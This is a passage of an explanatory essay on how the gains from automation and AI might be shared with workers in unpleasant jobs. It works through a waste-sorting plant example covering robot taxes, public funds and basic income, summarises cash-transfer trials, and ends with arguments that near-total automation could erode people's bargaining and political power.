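Many economists would say that the benefits of automation should be measured across the whole economy rather than in one plant. A sorter would need about 85 savings of 15 cents to make up for a real loss of roughly $13 a day, but people buy far more than 85 things, and machines have made a great many of them cheaper. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest through lower prices.

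Economic growth has also usually raised the incomes of the poor. *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor* (2016), by David Dollar, Tatjana Kleineberg and Aart Kraay, compared more than 100 countries over four decades and found that the incomes of the poorest 40% grew, on average, as fast as everyone else's. No scheme for sharing particular employers' savings has helped nearly as many people as growth has.

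Cheaper necessities can reduce economic compulsion even if nobody's income rises. Suppose food and rent cost $45 a day. Someone who earns $40 on the street can't live on it and has to take whatever job she is offered. If food and rent fall to $35, she can live without the job, poorly but perhaps acceptably.

In a 2026 scenario by the investment research firm Citrini, companies lay off staff because of AI, the staff stop spending and a recession follows. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* criticises the scenario for ignoring that the services those people used to provide would become cheaper, and that customers would then buy more of them.

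This is a fair criticism, but lower prices do least for people with the least money. A sorter who now earns $40 would be as well off as before only if everything she buys became about 24% cheaper, and machines can't lower some of those prices much. Rent may take a large part of a poor household's income, and machines can't make more land near the jobs. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show how cheap goods could even push up rents. If people spend less in total on machine-made goods, they have more money left to bid for housing. Rents need not rise if people respond to low prices by buying much more of those goods.

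Growth can also raise average living standards while some households get poorer. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, compared simulated economies with and without automation. In both, households have either high or low skills and sometimes switch groups. They can't insure against losing skilled work, so they save to protect themselves, and some have much more wealth than others.

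In the more optimistic of Bayraktar's two scenarios, automation greatly raises productivity, and total consumption is 18% higher than without it. Skilled workers' pay nearly doubles. But average consumption among low-skilled households with little wealth is 17% lower, because their income from work is about a quarter lower and they own too little for investment income to make up the difference.

In the pessimistic scenario, total consumption falls by about half. Much of the fall comes from the assumption that automation makes it harder for people to become skilled. When Bayraktar assumed that automation makes it easier to become skilled, and kept the amount of automation the same, consumption was nearly twice as high, though still slightly below its level without automation. Bayraktar chose many of the important figures instead of measuring them, so the results can't be used to judge how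 likely either outcome is. They do show that a rise in total consumption doesn't guarantee that the people most likely to take bad jobs will benefit.

### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates how AI might divide American income between workers and owners of capital by 2030. It assumes that AI can take over cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) but not physical work. People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in other occupations, which takes time. The three scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do, how widely companies use it and how often it replaces people instead of helping them.

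| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (GDP) | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total income from work | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of all income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

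In the extreme scenario, the economy is almost a third larger, but workers as a group earn practically the same as they would have without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all the gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers would protect their incomes and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. That share is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. They point out that no country has ever made transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

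The split depends heavily on how quickly investors can build more machines and data centres. If they can build as many as they like without needing a higher return, competition among them brings returns back to normal, and the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 30% higher than without AI. If building is slow and difficult, the average wage ends up 9% lower, because the owners of scarce equipment can charge more for it. The same kind of competition decides how much the plant's supplier can charge.

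The 33.6% rise in wages outside cognitive work is the most striking figure for people in dirty and tiring jobs. Cheaper design and planning, for example, would let builders start more projects and so need more people on site. If cleaners and waste sorters shared in that wage rise, employers would have to offer much higher pay to fill the worst jobs.

The model can't show whether they would. It treats all non-cognitive workers as one group with a single wage, so an electrician and a cleaner gain equally by assumption. It also leaves out progress in robotics, including any machine that could sort waste for $80. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a simpler account of the same research, lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better seen as a thought experiment.

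### When competing companies automate too much

Korinek and colleagues also leave out how companies are affected when dismissed workers buy less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (*The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026) argue that this effect can lead companies to automate so much that their owners end up worse off.

In their example, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI does the same task for $30, so a company saves $70 each time it replaces a person. Dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales for every task that one of its companies automates. If seven equal companies share the market, the company that automates loses only $5 of those sales, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

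Each further task costs more to hand over to AI than the last. A company that looks only at its own profit keeps automating until the next task costs $65 to hand over, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales. If the owners of all seven companies could decide together, they would stop at $35. With the costs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume, the companies automate 65% of their tasks, although 35% would give the owners the highest total profit. Averaged over all of a company's tasks, automation adds less than $2 of profit per task at 65%, compared with about $6 at 35%.

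Knowing all this doesn't help the owners. Each company earns more by automating, no matter what its rivals do, so any of them would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back. A single company controlling the whole market would stop automating at 35%, because it would bear the entire loss of sales.

The size of the problem depends on where owners spend their money. In the basic version of the model, they spend none of it on the industry's products. If they spent half of it on those products, the companies would still automate about 61% of their tasks. The rate would fall to 35% only if owners spent all of it there. Money they spend in other industries also creates jobs, but a model of one industry can't include those jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that if several industries laid off workers at once, they would reduce one another's sales and make the problem worse.

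Rich shareholders probably spend less of any gain than workers would. Bayraktar estimates that a dollar's rise in the value of American shares leads to only about 1.6 cents of extra spending. But a dollar's worth of shares may bring in only a few cents of income a year, so owners could be spending a fair part of that income.

A more serious problem is that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the loss by adding up wages and profits, without counting what buyers gain from lower prices. In their basic model, the industry produces as much after automation as before. When workers have less to spend, the same goods sell for less, and people whose incomes have held up can buy more of them. Society as a whole is therefore not necessarily worse off, even if the owners and the dismissed workers are. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs on the scale they have in mind have not yet happened,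 and that companies would automate too little if dismissed workers moved into better-paid jobs.

The waste-sorting plant is an extreme case of a company that doesn't bear the losses it causes. It sells its services to the town, so when the sorters have less to spend, it loses hardly anything, while the people who sold them lunch lose much more.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a related case in which the money leaves the area. Local businesses such as law offices and design studios either keep a team of specialists who work with AI or let AI do much of the team's work. The specialists spend their wages nearby, while fees for AI go to a supplier elsewhere. If every firm keeps its team, there is enough local demand to pay for all the teams. If every firm automates, local demand shrinks so much that a firm would lose money by rebuilding its team unless others did the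 same. Both situations can last, but all the firms earn more when they keep their teams.

Banerjee and Wang find that this can happen even if local people own the firms, because the fees still leave the area. They assume that clients will pay extra for the work of a full team, which is plausible for architects but less so for waste sorters. Their point about fees still applies to the plant, because $8,000 a day would go to the supplier even if townspeople owned every share.

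### Robot taxes, worker ownership and public funds

The usual proposals for sharing the gains from automation would give the money to different people. At the plant, they would divide up the $1,500 as follows:

| Arrangement | Who receives the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A robot tax of just under $10 per worker-day | The government, while the plant's owner keeps the rest | Almost $1,000 a day, enough for nearly $10 per sorter |
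| The sorters own the plant | The sorters | $15 a day each |
| A public fund owns the plant for the whole town | Every adult | 15 cents a day each |

A robot tax is a charge on employers who use machines in place of people. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is its best-known supporter. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports his complaint that the American tax system encourages companies to replace people with machines. Research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo supports him. In 2020 they estimated that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25% to 33%, but equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) explains that Gates would define a unit of labour and charge the equivalent of a payroll tax on it, whether a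 person or a machine did the work.

If the plant had to pay a tax of 10% of the old wage for every worker-day it automated, the government would collect $950 a day, and the plant would still buy the machines. At $11 per worker-day, the plant would do better to keep the sorters and cut their pay to $90. The tax would then raise nothing, and the sorters would keep a dirty job that a machine could have done. In Bayraktar's simulations, too, the tax rate that stops automation altogether raises no revenue. When the simulated government directed the money towards people with low earnings and little wealth, the poorest low-skilled group received more than twice as much as from equal payments to everyone.

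Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a robot tax because it would slow automation down. In their example, the right rate is $30 per automated task, equal to the sales that a company's rivals lose. They reject a tax on profits because a company that keeps three-quarters of its profit will automate just as much as one that keeps it all. That is an advantage when the work is unpleasant, because a 25% profits tax would leave a plant with a good reason to buy the machines and still raise some money for the workers they replace. In practice, taxes on profits can also discourage investment, though unlike a robot tax they aren't designed to.

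Other economists favour a much smaller robot tax. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best rate for the United States was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They weighed the benefits of greater equality against the losses from discouraging useful machines.

Governments could also tax AI instead of robots. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, so much of it would go to the people hired to do this work. A dismissed office worker would benefit directly only by getting one of these jobs.

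Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, proposes in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (2026) that companies be allowed to avoid an automation tax by sharing their savings. They could give workers a four-day week at full pay, cut prices or pay a dividend to the people they had displaced. The plant has few workers left who could benefit from a shorter week, and each former sorter would get 15 cents a day from a price cut, compared with $15 from a dividend.

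Worker ownership would also change the decision to automate. An ordinary owner buys the machines as soon as they cost less than the sorters. If the sorters owned the plant, each would compare her $95 job, worth $52.78 to her, with the $40 she could earn selling on the street plus her share of the saving. She would vote for the machines only if they cost less than about $82 per worker-day, so at $80 she would narrowly favour them. Owners who do the work themselves therefore have a reason to wait for a machine that makes them better off, but no more reason than anyone else to consider the street sellers.

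Companies are unlikely to give workers shares out of self-interest. In the example with seven companies, a dollar that one of them gave its workers would bring back only about seven cents in sales. Workers who buy shares in their employer risk losing their savings and their job at the same time. Most people in the worst jobs can't afford shares at all, as Delhi found when it asked sewer cleaners for a deposit on its trucks. Bayraktar tested wider ownership by raising the share of automation profits that went to domestic households from zero to 60%. Total consumption rose by about 1.5%, but poor households gained little because the profits went to people who already owned capital.

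A public fund avoids this difficulty by holding shares on behalf of people who could not afford to buy them. The British economist James Meade proposed in *Agathotopia* (1989) that the state should own about half the country's capital, without managing the companies, and pay the income to citizens as a dividend. This is close to Wilde's idea that everyone should own the machines, though Meade would have left the other half in private hands.

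Norway and Alaska each have a fund that began with oil money. Norway's owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and the government spends part of the return on public services. Alaska's pays every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Funds like these can hold shares in the companies that make the machines, wherever they are, and so recover some of the profit that a town loses when it pays an outside supplier. But they can recover only profit, and much of the plant's $8,000 pays for materials and other people's work. Alaska's dividend comes to roughly $3 to $5 a day, less than the $12.78 each sorter would need to be as well off as before.

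## Whether income without a job lets people refuse bad work

Most schemes for sharing the savings from automation pay people only after machines have taken their jobs. Some writers would instead give everyone an income first, whether or not they work. They argue that people could then turn down the worst jobs, and employers would have to find another way to get the work done.

Joseph Charlier published a plan for a guaranteed income in Brussels in 1848. He expected the income to make workers choosier, so that industries with disagreeable jobs would have to raise wages. He thought this would fairly reward the people he called pariahs, who did useful and irksome work in return for misery.

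In *Basic income*, Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght quote Charlier and describe how an employer today might respond when a lousy job no longer attracts enough people. The employer may buy machines to do it. If machines can't do the job or cost too much, the employer has to make it more attractive and, if that fails, pay more. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would be happy to see such jobs pay better than their own.

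### The power to say no

A basic income is a regular cash payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. Van Parijs and Vanderborght think it would help people refuse work that is both badly paid and unpleasant, because they wouldn't have to look for work to receive the payment. They think it would also help people accept jobs that pay little but are enjoyable or teach them something, since they would keep the payment when they took a job.

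Van Parijs thinks freedom depends on what people have the means to do, as well as on what others allow them to do. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues that a larger basic income makes it easier to become self-employed, work part-time or take a pay cut for a job with other attractions. He wants the highest basic income an economy can sustain. That could be more or less than people need to live on, according to the encyclopedia article *Basic Income* (2022).

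Karl Widerquist, an American philosopher, holds that the payment has to cover basic needs. His *Property and the Power to Say No* (2006) defines a free person as someone with the effective power to accept or refuse cooperation with other willing people. According to a summary of his later book, *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2024), people who can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else are effectively forced labourers.

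Widerquist blames property law for the position of workers who own no property. If nobody owned the land, people could farm, hunt or gather without asking anyone's permission. Ownership prevents this, so he thinks owners owe an income to those without property. He is answering Nozick, who thought a worker with terrible options could still choose voluntarily if everyone else had acted within their rights. Widerquist's argument is about what gives owners the right to exclude people, so it doesn't depend on people being able to feed themselves by hunting, which few could do today even on unowned land.

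In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams demand full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic. They expect the basic income to raise wages in the worst jobs, which would give employers a stronger reason to automate them.

### What a payment does to the sorters' pay

Before the waste-sorting plant automates, its sorters earn $95 a day, could make $50 on the street and would refuse anything under $90. The plant has turned down machines that cost $110 per worker-day. Suppose every adult in the town now receives $50 a day from outside.

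A sorter who refuses the job has her street earnings and the payment. If she takes the job, she has her wage and the payment. She still wants 1.8 times what she would otherwise have, so with *b* for her fallback and *T* for the payment, she accepts only if:

wage + *T* ≥ *k* × (*b* + *T*)

Moving *T* to the other side gives:

reservation wage = *k* × *b* + (*k* − 1) × *T*

With *k* at 1.8 and both *b* and *T* at $50, she wants $90 + $40 = $130. The sorters therefore leave, and the plant buys the $110 machines instead of raising pay by $35. Any payment above $25 a day would have the same result.

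For an ordinary job, *k* is 1, so *T* drops out of the formula and a sorter will still take clean work for anything above $50. If she likes a job enough to do it for less than her fallback, the payment lowers the wage she will accept. When *k* is 0.9, for example, that wage falls from $45 to $40.

The payment also gives an employer without a suitable machine more reason to improve a bad job. Better gloves and ventilation might reduce *k* from 1.8 to 1.5. This would lower the sorters' reservation wage by $15 without the payment (from $90 to $75) and by $30 with it (from $130 to $100), so the payment doubles what the plant can afford to spend on improvements.

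When the plant dismisses the sorters and they crowd onto the street, each sorter earns $40 a day there and receives the $50 payment, for a total of $90. This is far better for her than the old job, which was worth about as much to her as $52.78 from clean work. To hire her for another unpleasant job, an employer would have to offer $112 a day, compared with $72 if she had no payment. If food and rent cost $45 a day, the payment alone covers them, so she is no longer under economic compulsion.

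This depends on people wanting a larger premium for dirty work as their incomes rise. If a sorter always wanted exactly $40 more than she could get elsewhere, she would accept $90 with or without the payment. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a theoretical model of job search to reach the same conclusion, that an unconditional payment changes nothing in the labour market unless extra income changes how people value pay, comfort and time. People generally buy more comfort as they get richer, but nobody has measured the 1.8 in the example.

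The conditions attached to a payment matter as much as its size. Suppose the town instead pays $70 a day to people without work and stops paying if they earn anything. This benefit would replace a sorter's street earnings. She would then want $126 to sort waste, almost as much as with the universal payment, but she would also refuse an ordinary job that paid less than $70.

| Payment | Least she would accept for sorting | Least she would accept for an ordinary job |
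|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | $50 |
| $50 to everyone | $130 | $50 |
| $70 only to people without work | $126 | $70 |
| $50 only to people employed by someone else | $40 | $0 |

Critics often object that a basic income would subsidise low-paying employers. They would be right in the case shown in the last row, where the sorter receives $50 only while she has an employer, so the plant can offer her as little as $40. Van Parijs and Vanderborght also argue that a duty to work would turn the payment into a subsidy for employers. Without that duty, it subsidises only jobs that people find attractive for other reasons.

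### Who pays

Paying 10,000 adults $50 a day costs $500,000 a day. Savings from the plant's machines would cover little of this. Even at $80 per worker-day, they come to only 15 cents a day per adult, and a payment of that size would raise a sorter's reservation wage by 12 cents.

The town could tax wages instead. If the 9,500 adults who are neither sorters nor street sellers have ordinary jobs at $120 a day, a tax of about 44% on their wages would cover the cost. Each of them would pay $52.63 and get $50 back, a net cost of $2.63. Van Parijs and Vanderborght emphasise that much of the apparent cost of a universal payment is money returned to the households that paid it.

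But a 44% tax makes ordinary jobs less attractive if street sellers don't pay it. A job then has to pay about $89 a day to match $50 from the street. A $120 job leaves the worker only about $17 a day better off than street selling, compared with $70 before the tax. Paying the $70 benefit only to the sorters and street sellers would cost at most $35,000 a day, which a 3% tax would cover. The town therefore has to choose between a high tax on all workers and a benefit that discourages its poorest people from taking ordinary jobs, unless it has oil money or a large public fund.

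### What recipients did in cash trials

In the United States, two non-profits gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas, and $50 a month to another 2,000 people for comparison. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that a guaranteed income reduced the share of recipients in work by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients also worked one to two hours less a week on average, mostly because some left their main job rather than a second job. Their periods without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. Some people therefore used the money to leave a job or put off taking one.

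Recipients' jobs were no better overall, and the results rule out even a small improvement. The researchers asked people in work about pay, benefits, training, job security and daily working life, using 35 main measures. Recipients' hourly pay was 13 cents lower on average, and a gain of more than 58 cents was very unlikely. If the people who left work had come mainly from the worst jobs, the average quality of the remaining jobs should have risen, but only a little, because few people left.

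Recipients showed some signs of having become more selective. They were more likely to look for work but applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs over three months than the other group, which averaged 5.5. More of them said they would only take jobs with interesting work or flexible hours. These differences could be due to chance, given how many questions the researchers asked. Recipients may also have had few better jobs to choose from, and someone whose payments will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job she dislikes.

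The German trial studied by Bernhard and colleagues showed even less sign of people refusing work. From June 2021, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years, while 1,580 similar people did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month at the start. Recipients were as likely as the others to have a job. They reported working 1.3 hours less a week, but that difference could be due to chance.

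Recipients were also no more likely than non-recipients to change employer. Averaged over the three years, about 21% of recipients and 25% of non-recipients were working for a new employer. Recipients said they would need €2,424 a month to accept a new job, slightly less than the €2,497 non-recipients wanted, and both groups had similar standards for working conditions. Recipients sent fewer job applications.

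DW, by contrast, reported that significantly more recipients had changed jobs, and described a woman who had managed to leave a call centre. Bernhard and colleagues used employers' reports to the social security system, which are a better guide to how common such moves were. Frankfurt School (2025), which took part in the project, said recipients were more satisfied at work. Knowing they could afford to leave may have made some people happier to stay.

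Unlike the sorters, most of the German participants already had a tolerable income and could have claimed benefits if they lost it. The trial also had only 107 recipients, which may have been too few to detect a modest change in how often people turned down bad jobs.

American cities and charities have run smaller trials. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or roughly $12,000 each. That is enough to help someone through a bad year but not to live on for long.

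Campaigners sometimes use these trials to argue that cash helps people find work. Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that employment rose from 37% to 66% during a trial in Seattle. This before-and-after comparison can't show how many participants would have found work anyway, or whether they took jobs they wanted or jobs they couldn't refuse.

### When a whole town receives the money

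A trial that pays people scattered across a region can't test whether employers would improve bad jobs. If only one sorter at the plant received $50 a day, she would quit, and the plant would hire someone else for $95. The plant would have to improve the job only if most of the people willing to do it received the money.

In the 1970s, an experiment called Mincome came closer to this in the Canadian town of Dauphin, Manitoba. It offered every low-income household there a guaranteed income that was enough to cover basic needs. The payment shrank as a household earned more, so it partly resembled the $70 benefit in the example.

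Calnitsky (2020), in *The employer response to the guaranteed annual income*, used an old survey of firms to test whether the income had subsidised low wages or forced employers to compete for workers. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2020), in *Exit strategy or exit trap*, quote his main findings. Firms in Dauphin, where the income was paid, raised advertised wages and pay for new staff. Firms elsewhere did not raise advertised wages, and their pay for new staff grew more slowly. Dauphin's firms also received fewer applications and hired fewer people.

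We would expect these results if people had become more willing to refuse badly paid work. They come from one small town, where other local changes might have affected wages, but they are better evidence about employers than any of the trials that paid scattered individuals.

Alaska pays its dividend to residents statewide, with no end date. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that the dividend had no effect on total employment and increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. At $3 to $5 a day, it would raise the lowest wage the sorters would accept by only $2.40 to $4, so it is too small to show much about whether people would refuse bad jobs.

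### When other employers want the workers

In the plant formula, an extra dollar a day from another job raises a sorter's reservation wage by $1.80, while an extra dollar of universal payment raises it by 80 cents. This is because she gives up the other earnings when she takes the sorting job but keeps the payment. Better job offers should therefore strengthen a worker's position more than a universal payment of the same size.

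The American labour shortage after the worst of the pandemic, when low-paid workers had plenty of other job offers, gives this some support. According to NBER's *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets*, hourly wages at the 10th percentile rose by 6.4% after inflation between January 2020 and September 2022, while wages fell by 0.7% in the middle and 2.7% near the top.

Autor and colleagues found that the gains went mainly to workers who changed employers. Young people without degrees became more likely to leave badly paying employers in particular, and many moved to firms that paid more. In the Illinois and Texas trial, by contrast, recipients had more money but no more job offers than anyone else.

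Government payments during the pandemic may also have helped people hold out for better offers. But the extra federal unemployment benefits ended in September 2021, and low-paid workers' pay gains continued for some time afterwards. The research is about pay, so it doesn't show whether the new jobs were cleaner or safer.

A government can also provide an alternative job. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) compares basic income with job guarantees, including one in Marienthal, Austria, which offered work to the long-term unemployed. If the sorters' town guaranteed everyone a clean job at $70 a day, the sorters would want $126 to sort waste, the same as with the $70 benefit. The guarantee would protect people who want to work, but it would not let them refuse all employment, as Widerquist's income would.

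### Whether people could afford to refuse

Many proposed payments are too small to live on. Van Parijs and Vanderborght mention plans for about €600 a month in Belgium and €500 in France, both below the official poverty line. They argue that a payment can help someone choose a better job even if she couldn't live on it. In the example, $6.25 a day is enough to make the sorters turn down $95.

Birnbaum and De Wispelaere think this overlooks what else people lose by leaving. A worker needs a comparable or better job to go to, as well as money to live on in the meantime. Quitting may cost her pension rights or sickness insurance, and future employers may distrust a gap in her work history. If her mother looks after her children, she can't easily move to another town for work. An employer who knows this can safely ignore her threat to quit.

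They also warn that a government might pay for a basic income by cutting other benefits. Suppose a waste sorter can't earn anything on the street but would receive $70 a day in benefits if she didn't work. She can refuse to sort waste for less than $126. If a universal payment of $50 replaces her benefit, she will accept only $40. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would prevent this by topping up the payment for anyone whose current benefit is larger, so that they don't lose income, but a government short of money might not do so.

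Work can also provide company, purpose and standing, which a payment doesn't replace. *What is Work For* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if the income were 120% of their salary. Among blue-collar workers, 17% said they would stay.

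People who worked mainly for the money typically said they would leave their jobs if they could get 70% of their pay without working. A sorter in the example would leave for about 56% of hers. The offer was hypothetical, and few people in the trials left work, but they could keep the payment while working and knew it would end. Still, the survey suggests that most people stay in their jobs at least partly because they need the income, and that a minority would do some of society's manual work even if they didn't need it.

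The American political theorist Alex Gourevitch objects that the power to leave a job is different from power within it. A warehouse picker with a basic income can quit when her target triples, but the manager still sets the target for everyone who stays. Strikers stop working without giving up their jobs and try to change conditions for everyone at the workplace. Gourevitch therefore thinks workers need collective control as well as income.

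The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright had argued some years earlier that a basic income would also strengthen workers collectively, because it would serve as a permanent strike fund. A sorter who still received $50 a day while on strike could hold out for much longer. But the fund would help only if the workers organised, and the plant would never pay them more than $110 a day while it could buy a machine for the same amount.

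Gourevitch also points out that giving people an income doesn't get sewers cleaned or food grown. Some people can live without working only if others, or machines, produce what they buy. If too many people refuse necessary jobs, either wages must rise until enough of them return, or there will be less to buy, so prices will rise and the $50 will no longer cover food and rent. A society will therefore find it harder to afford a generous payment before it has machines to do much of its unpleasant work.

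### People who don't receive the payment

Employers might fill bad jobs with people who don't qualify for the payment. Suppose 100 migrants arrive in the town who could otherwise earn only $50 a day on the street. The plant can hire them for $95 and has no reason to buy the $110 machines. The former sorters can refuse the work, but only because people with fewer rights now do it.

The governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two oil-rich states on the Persian Gulf, support their citizens generously with public jobs and benefits. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the building and cleaning. For many of these workers, the right to stay depends on having an employer.

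Van Parijs and Vanderborght would pay the income to all legal residents. This would protect legal migrants but not those without papers, and voters might respond by admitting fewer people. If the town instead set a minimum wage of $130 for sorting, the plant would buy the machines, and the migrants would lose the best job open to them, as the dismissed sorters did.

The same problem arises across borders, because a payment in Britain gives a miner in another country no more power to refuse bad work. Lewis and Bell, in *(Why We Can’t) Let the Machines Do It*, object that Srnicek and Williams's programme would still rely on dangerous, badly paid mining for the machines' materials, and on prisoners who assemble electronics. They also doubt that robots could relieve the women who do most of the world's care work. Srnicek and Williams do call for an end to mass incarceration, but the objection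 about miners holds unless miners also receive the payment or machines take over the mining.

### If machines did nearly all the work

If machines could eventually do almost everything more cheaply than people, including mining and care, no employer would need anyone for unpleasant work, so nobody would have to take it. People would still need money, and nearly all would have to get it from a public payment or things they owned.

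This would end their dependence on employers but make them much more dependent on whoever controlled the payment. If the town council cut it from $50 to $20 a day now, a former sorter who earned $40 on the street would have $60, still enough for food and rent. Once machines had taken over street selling too, the same cut would leave her with only $20, too little to live on.

Dockers, miners and refuse collectors have won concessions because cities can't function for long without them. The power to refuse cooperation that Widerquist describes protects people from hardship, but it puts pressure on others only while they want that cooperation. If machines did all the work, people would have no labour to withhold, and the machines' owners would lose nothing in a general strike.

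Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. These needs give institutions a reason to look after people's interests. As AI takes over each role, that reason weakens, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans to seize power. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore its citizens, who may then lose the political influence they would need to reverse the change.

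In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case by analogy with the "resource curse" of some oil-rich countries. A ruler who lives off taxes on a productive population gains by providing schools, roads and health care. One who lives off oil has less reason to, because the money keeps coming even if the people are poor. Drago and Laine fear that AI would put many more governments and companies in the position of the oil-funded ruler.

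The evidence from oil states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross has argued that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them less democratic. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, but it already had strong institutions, and its government still depended on its citizens' work. Its example therefore offers only limited reassurance about a society where that work has no value.

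Voting also offers protection. Retired people can't strike, yet democratic governments pay them large pensions, partly because so many of them vote. This is good reason to doubt that people without jobs must be powerless. But pensioners also have the support of younger workers, who expect to retire one day and whose labour governments still need. Nobody has seen how well voting protects people when hardly anyone's labour is necessary.

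Ownership could make the income more secure, because people who held shares in the machines would be entitled to dividends without having to ask each year. But governments can change property rights too. In 2016 Alaska's governor halved that year's dividend to about $1,000 to save money, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans could fall back on wages, but people living only on dividends could not.

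The danger would also be smaller if machines left people a substantial amount of work. Those who did it could strike, and might strike on behalf of others, as unions sometimes have. If the remaining work needed only a few specialists, everyone else would depend on the specialists' goodwill.

Drago and Laine want to spread control of AI widely, develop systems that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions. Workers could help bring this about by demanding shares, voting rights and legal guarantees while employers and governments still need their labor. Under near-total automation, they could no longer back such demands with a strike.
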